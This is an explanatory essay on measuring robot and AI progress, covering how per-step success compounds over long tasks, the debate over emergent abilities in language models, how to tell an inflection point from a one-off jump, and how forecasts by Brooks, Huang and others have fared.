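| Success per step | Ten steps | Thirty steps | Ten steps, with one retry at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | 66% |
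| 90% | 35% | 4% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 99.9% |

When a robot's success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, it goes from failing nearly every ten-step job to finishing nine out of ten. Each additional percentage point per step adds only about 1.4 points to the success rate for the whole job when the robot is at 80%, but about nine points when it is at 99%.

The same formula can create an apparent slowdown. If a robot starts out failing at 40% of steps and halves that figure every year, its success rate on ten-step jobs goes from 0.6% to 11%, 35%, 60%, 78% and then 88%. An observer would see almost no success at first, then rapid gains, then smaller ones, although the robot improved at the same pace throughout. Success rates on longer jobs start to climb later, so a robot can seem to master bussing a table in one year and tidying a whole kitchen in another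 without any change in the pace of improvement.

Some leaps of this kind are real. The last column shows a robot that notices each failure and retries the step once, with the same chance of success as before. At 80% per step, this new ability raises its overall success rate from 11% to 66%. The calculation assumes that a failed step does no damage, which is true of a missed grasp but not of a spilled drink.

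The formula also gives a rough idea of how much of Astra's improvement a threshold could explain. Astra scored 22.5% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, 25 times GPT-5.5's 0.9%. If every task had ten equally hard, independent steps, the success rate per step would be 62% for GPT-5.5 and 86% for Astra. So the 25-fold figure exaggerates the change in underlying skill, but failures per step would still have fallen by almost two-thirds. RoboDojo's actual tasks are more varied than this, and comparing the two models' progress scores would be a better check.

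### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language model researchers have argued about such leaps since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper argued that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes a well-known case, in which the ability to add three-digit numbers suddenly appeared in GPT-3 models at 13 billion parameters.

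The main challenge came in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most such leaps come from how answers are scored. If a language model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size, its chance of getting them all right is that chance raised to the power of the number of tokens, as with a robot's ten steps. This makes long correct answers seem to become possible all at once.

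Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they kept the model's answers but gave credit for each correct digit, the leap became a smooth rise. They also asked more questions and found that the smaller models were occasionally right, as the formula predicts. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

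Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that the harsh score is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is no use. He also said that a smooth score is most valuable if it predicts when the harsh score will leap, and he had seen no good evidence that it could. He added that even the smoother scores bent sharply on some tasks.

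How strongly Wei's first point applies to robots depends on the job. A robot that puts away 11 of 12 dishes has done most of the work, so partial credit describes its value fairly well, but a plug that is nine-tenths of the way into its socket is useless. Customers will therefore see a real leap on some jobs and gradual improvement on others, even if the policy improves smoothly on both.

Later experiments suggest that scoring methods don't explain every sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models and compared their test scores with their prediction error during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the error fell. On the other four, which used exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the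 error fell below about 2.2.

On two of those four tests, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to the right answer. This continuous score turned upward at about the same threshold. Another continuous measure, however, had been improving before that point, though they argue that its improvement did not always reflect better performance.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small networks were trained to add, with only their random starting numbers changed, the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score. A leap between two releases could therefore be partly due to luck in training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) recommends testing any claimed leap with a continuous score, with easy and hard tasks separated, and with differently worded instructions. It also suggests looking for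 changes inside the model that come before the visible leap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still described the suddenness of such leaps as contested.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate a robot's skill from how often it finishes a task. Schaeffer and colleagues are mostly right that an abrupt rise in finished tasks is weak evidence of an abrupt change in skill, but Wei is right that finished tasks are often what users pay for. Robot developers could report on both by publishing success rates for each step as well as for the whole job. Outsiders could then estimate when a job is about to become practical.

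### When the rate itself changes

None of this rules out a real acceleration. The rate of progress can change when its causes change, and there is a good argument that those causes changed in autumn 2026.

Until then, robot companies had to pay for most of the progress in robot policies. If a general language model can control a robot, they also benefit from the far larger budgets of companies such as OpenAI. These companies are now taking a direct interest in robots. Huxiu reports that OpenAI leased 200,000 square feet of space for robotics in March and greatly increased its robotics hiring in September, while ByteDance advertised dozens of robotics jobs. Their current models may be weak at precise work mainly because they have had little data on physical contact. When researchers at Tsinghua University gave Astra images of the pressure on its gripper as well as the camera views, its average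 success rate on a set of touch tasks rose from 76% to 94%, and its success rate at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%.

The models can also speed up the research. A student gave Astra one instruction, and it worked alone in a simulator for a day and a half until it had trained a robot hand to spin a pen. A team found that Astra labelled their training data better than people did, at about the same cost. If each model helps to build better policies, and those policies produce data for the next model, improvement could keep getting faster.

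This argument gives a plausible reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't show that faster progress will last. An *inflection point*, as the term is used here, is a lasting change in the rate of improvement. (In mathematics it is the point where a curve starts to bend the other way.) A single large jump is not enough. Suppose the best robot's rating has risen by 10 points a month, reaches 100, and then jumps to 150:

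| Month | Old trend | One-off step | Inflection point | Change of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 160 |
| 3 | 130 | 170 | 250 | 170 |

In the first month, nobody could tell the last three columns apart. After a one-off step, progress returns to the old pace from a higher level, while after an inflection point the faster pace continues. A change of test, such as a more generous time limit, adds 40 points to every robot's score. Rerunning the old robot under the new rules would reveal the change of test, because its month 0 score would become 140.

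To separate these explanations for autumn 2026, researchers would need to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same interface, time limit and help. They would also need results from several more releases, preferably by different companies, with some tests on real robots and on tasks the developers have not seen. Measuring success per step would show whether a threshold had exaggerated the change.

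This test looks demanding on Playground's index. At the pace since September, the leading rating would rise by about 620 points in six months, which would take four or five more releases with gains as large as those of the two in November. At the earlier two-year pace, it would rise by about 145 points, which would take only one such release. So one more impressive model would be weak evidence of an inflection point, while a steady series into summer 2027 would be strong evidence.

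The 15 years between Stanley's desert win and public driverless rides suggest that deployment could have its own inflection point at a different time, or none at all.

### What a yes-or-no question costs

Asking whether a breakthrough has happened discards most of what the evidence can show. Suppose forecasters have to say whether robots will complete at least 80% of household requests by the end of 2027, and the true figure is 79%. A forecaster who expected 78% and one who expected 20% would both answer no and get the same score. If they had forecast the success rate itself, the first would have earned credit for being almost exactly right, and both could have updated their estimates every few months instead of waiting until the end of 2027.

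Investors could not tell from a single breakthrough which companies would benefit. It may help suppliers of hardware and data but hurt companies that sell trained policies. People in the industry told Huxiu that investors had valued robot companies on the assumption that general AI models would not easily take over those companies' work. After Astra, investors began to ask whether robot companies' products might be replaced. Funding for these companies fell in September, although the market had already begun to cool. The Financial Times column warns against assuming that a technical breakthrough changes the economy just as much. An investor in a laundry robot would learn more from its interventions per hour and cost per towel than from news of a breakthrough.

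A rule that takes effect when general-purpose robots "arrive" would invite arguments about the date. It could also come too late for the first robots in homes and too early for robots that only sort parcels. Regulators could instead tie rules to particular conditions, such as working near children without supervision, which can apply as soon as any robot meets them.

A threshold is still appropriate when the decision is yes or no, such as whether a robot may work unattended in a nursery. If the limit is one harmful failure in 100,000 hours, a robot that averages one in 90,000 should not pass. But the regulator should publish the measured rate along with the verdict, so that readers can tell this robot, which is nearly ready, from one that fails every 1,000 hours.

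### Forecasts and their record

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has publicly graded them every year since. The table lists some of them alongside other forecasts.

| Forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI, between 2023 and 2027 | 2018 | Correct, with language models in 2023 |
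| Brooks: a laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, not before 2026 | 2018 | Not wrong; Brooks knew of none in July 2026 |
| Brooks: a robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, not before 2028 | 2018 | On course |
| Brooks: driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, not before 2032 | 2018 | Disputed |
| Huang: the ChatGPT moment for robots is just around the corner | January 2025 | No agreed test |
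| Huang: humanoids with human-level abilities in 2026 | January 2026 | Not met |
| Gao: robots that attempt spoken requests | September 2026 | Due by mid-2027 |
| Wang: robots that tidy a room when told to | October 2026 | Possible by the end of 2026, or in 2027 |

Brooks says his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. His record is good, but it looks better than it is because most of his robot predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can be wrong only if it happens sooner. Someone who predicted "not before 2050" for every invention would have a perfect record for decades. Brooks's predictions are more informative than that because many people in 2018 expected much faster progress, but they don't indicate when the robots will arrive.

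Judging an outcome can be as hard as predicting it. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks uses "hemming and hawing" for cases where a company seems to have delivered something but people are still helping behind the scenes. He includes Waymo's service because staff can send instructions to a car that can't handle a situation on its own. This keeps his 2032 prediction open, although Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week and many passengers would say he has already lost. His objection is reasonable, but an independent judge would be better because he is judging his own forecast.

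Brooks's newest robot forecast is no clearer than Huang's. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, but he also allows that it may improve markedly. Without a list of tasks, both sides could claim to have been right. A company head whom he criticises made a more definite prediction, that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030. That is about 13 million homes, so anyone will be able to check the prediction in four years.

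People have tended to underestimate what robots could soon do in a demonstration, as Holson did with his chores and Wang did with language models. But they have tended to expect routine use too early, as Congress did with the army's unmanned vehicles. Brooks's separate time scales explain why even a single forecaster can make both errors at once.

A few additions could make Gao's forecast a fair test. An independent group could choose 20 homes that Spirit AI has never visited and let the residents of each make ten requests. The group would record the share of requests the robot attempts sensibly, the share it finishes, and every case of human help. If Gao stated his expected figures now, the results in July 2027 would be informative whether or not anyone called them a breakthrough.
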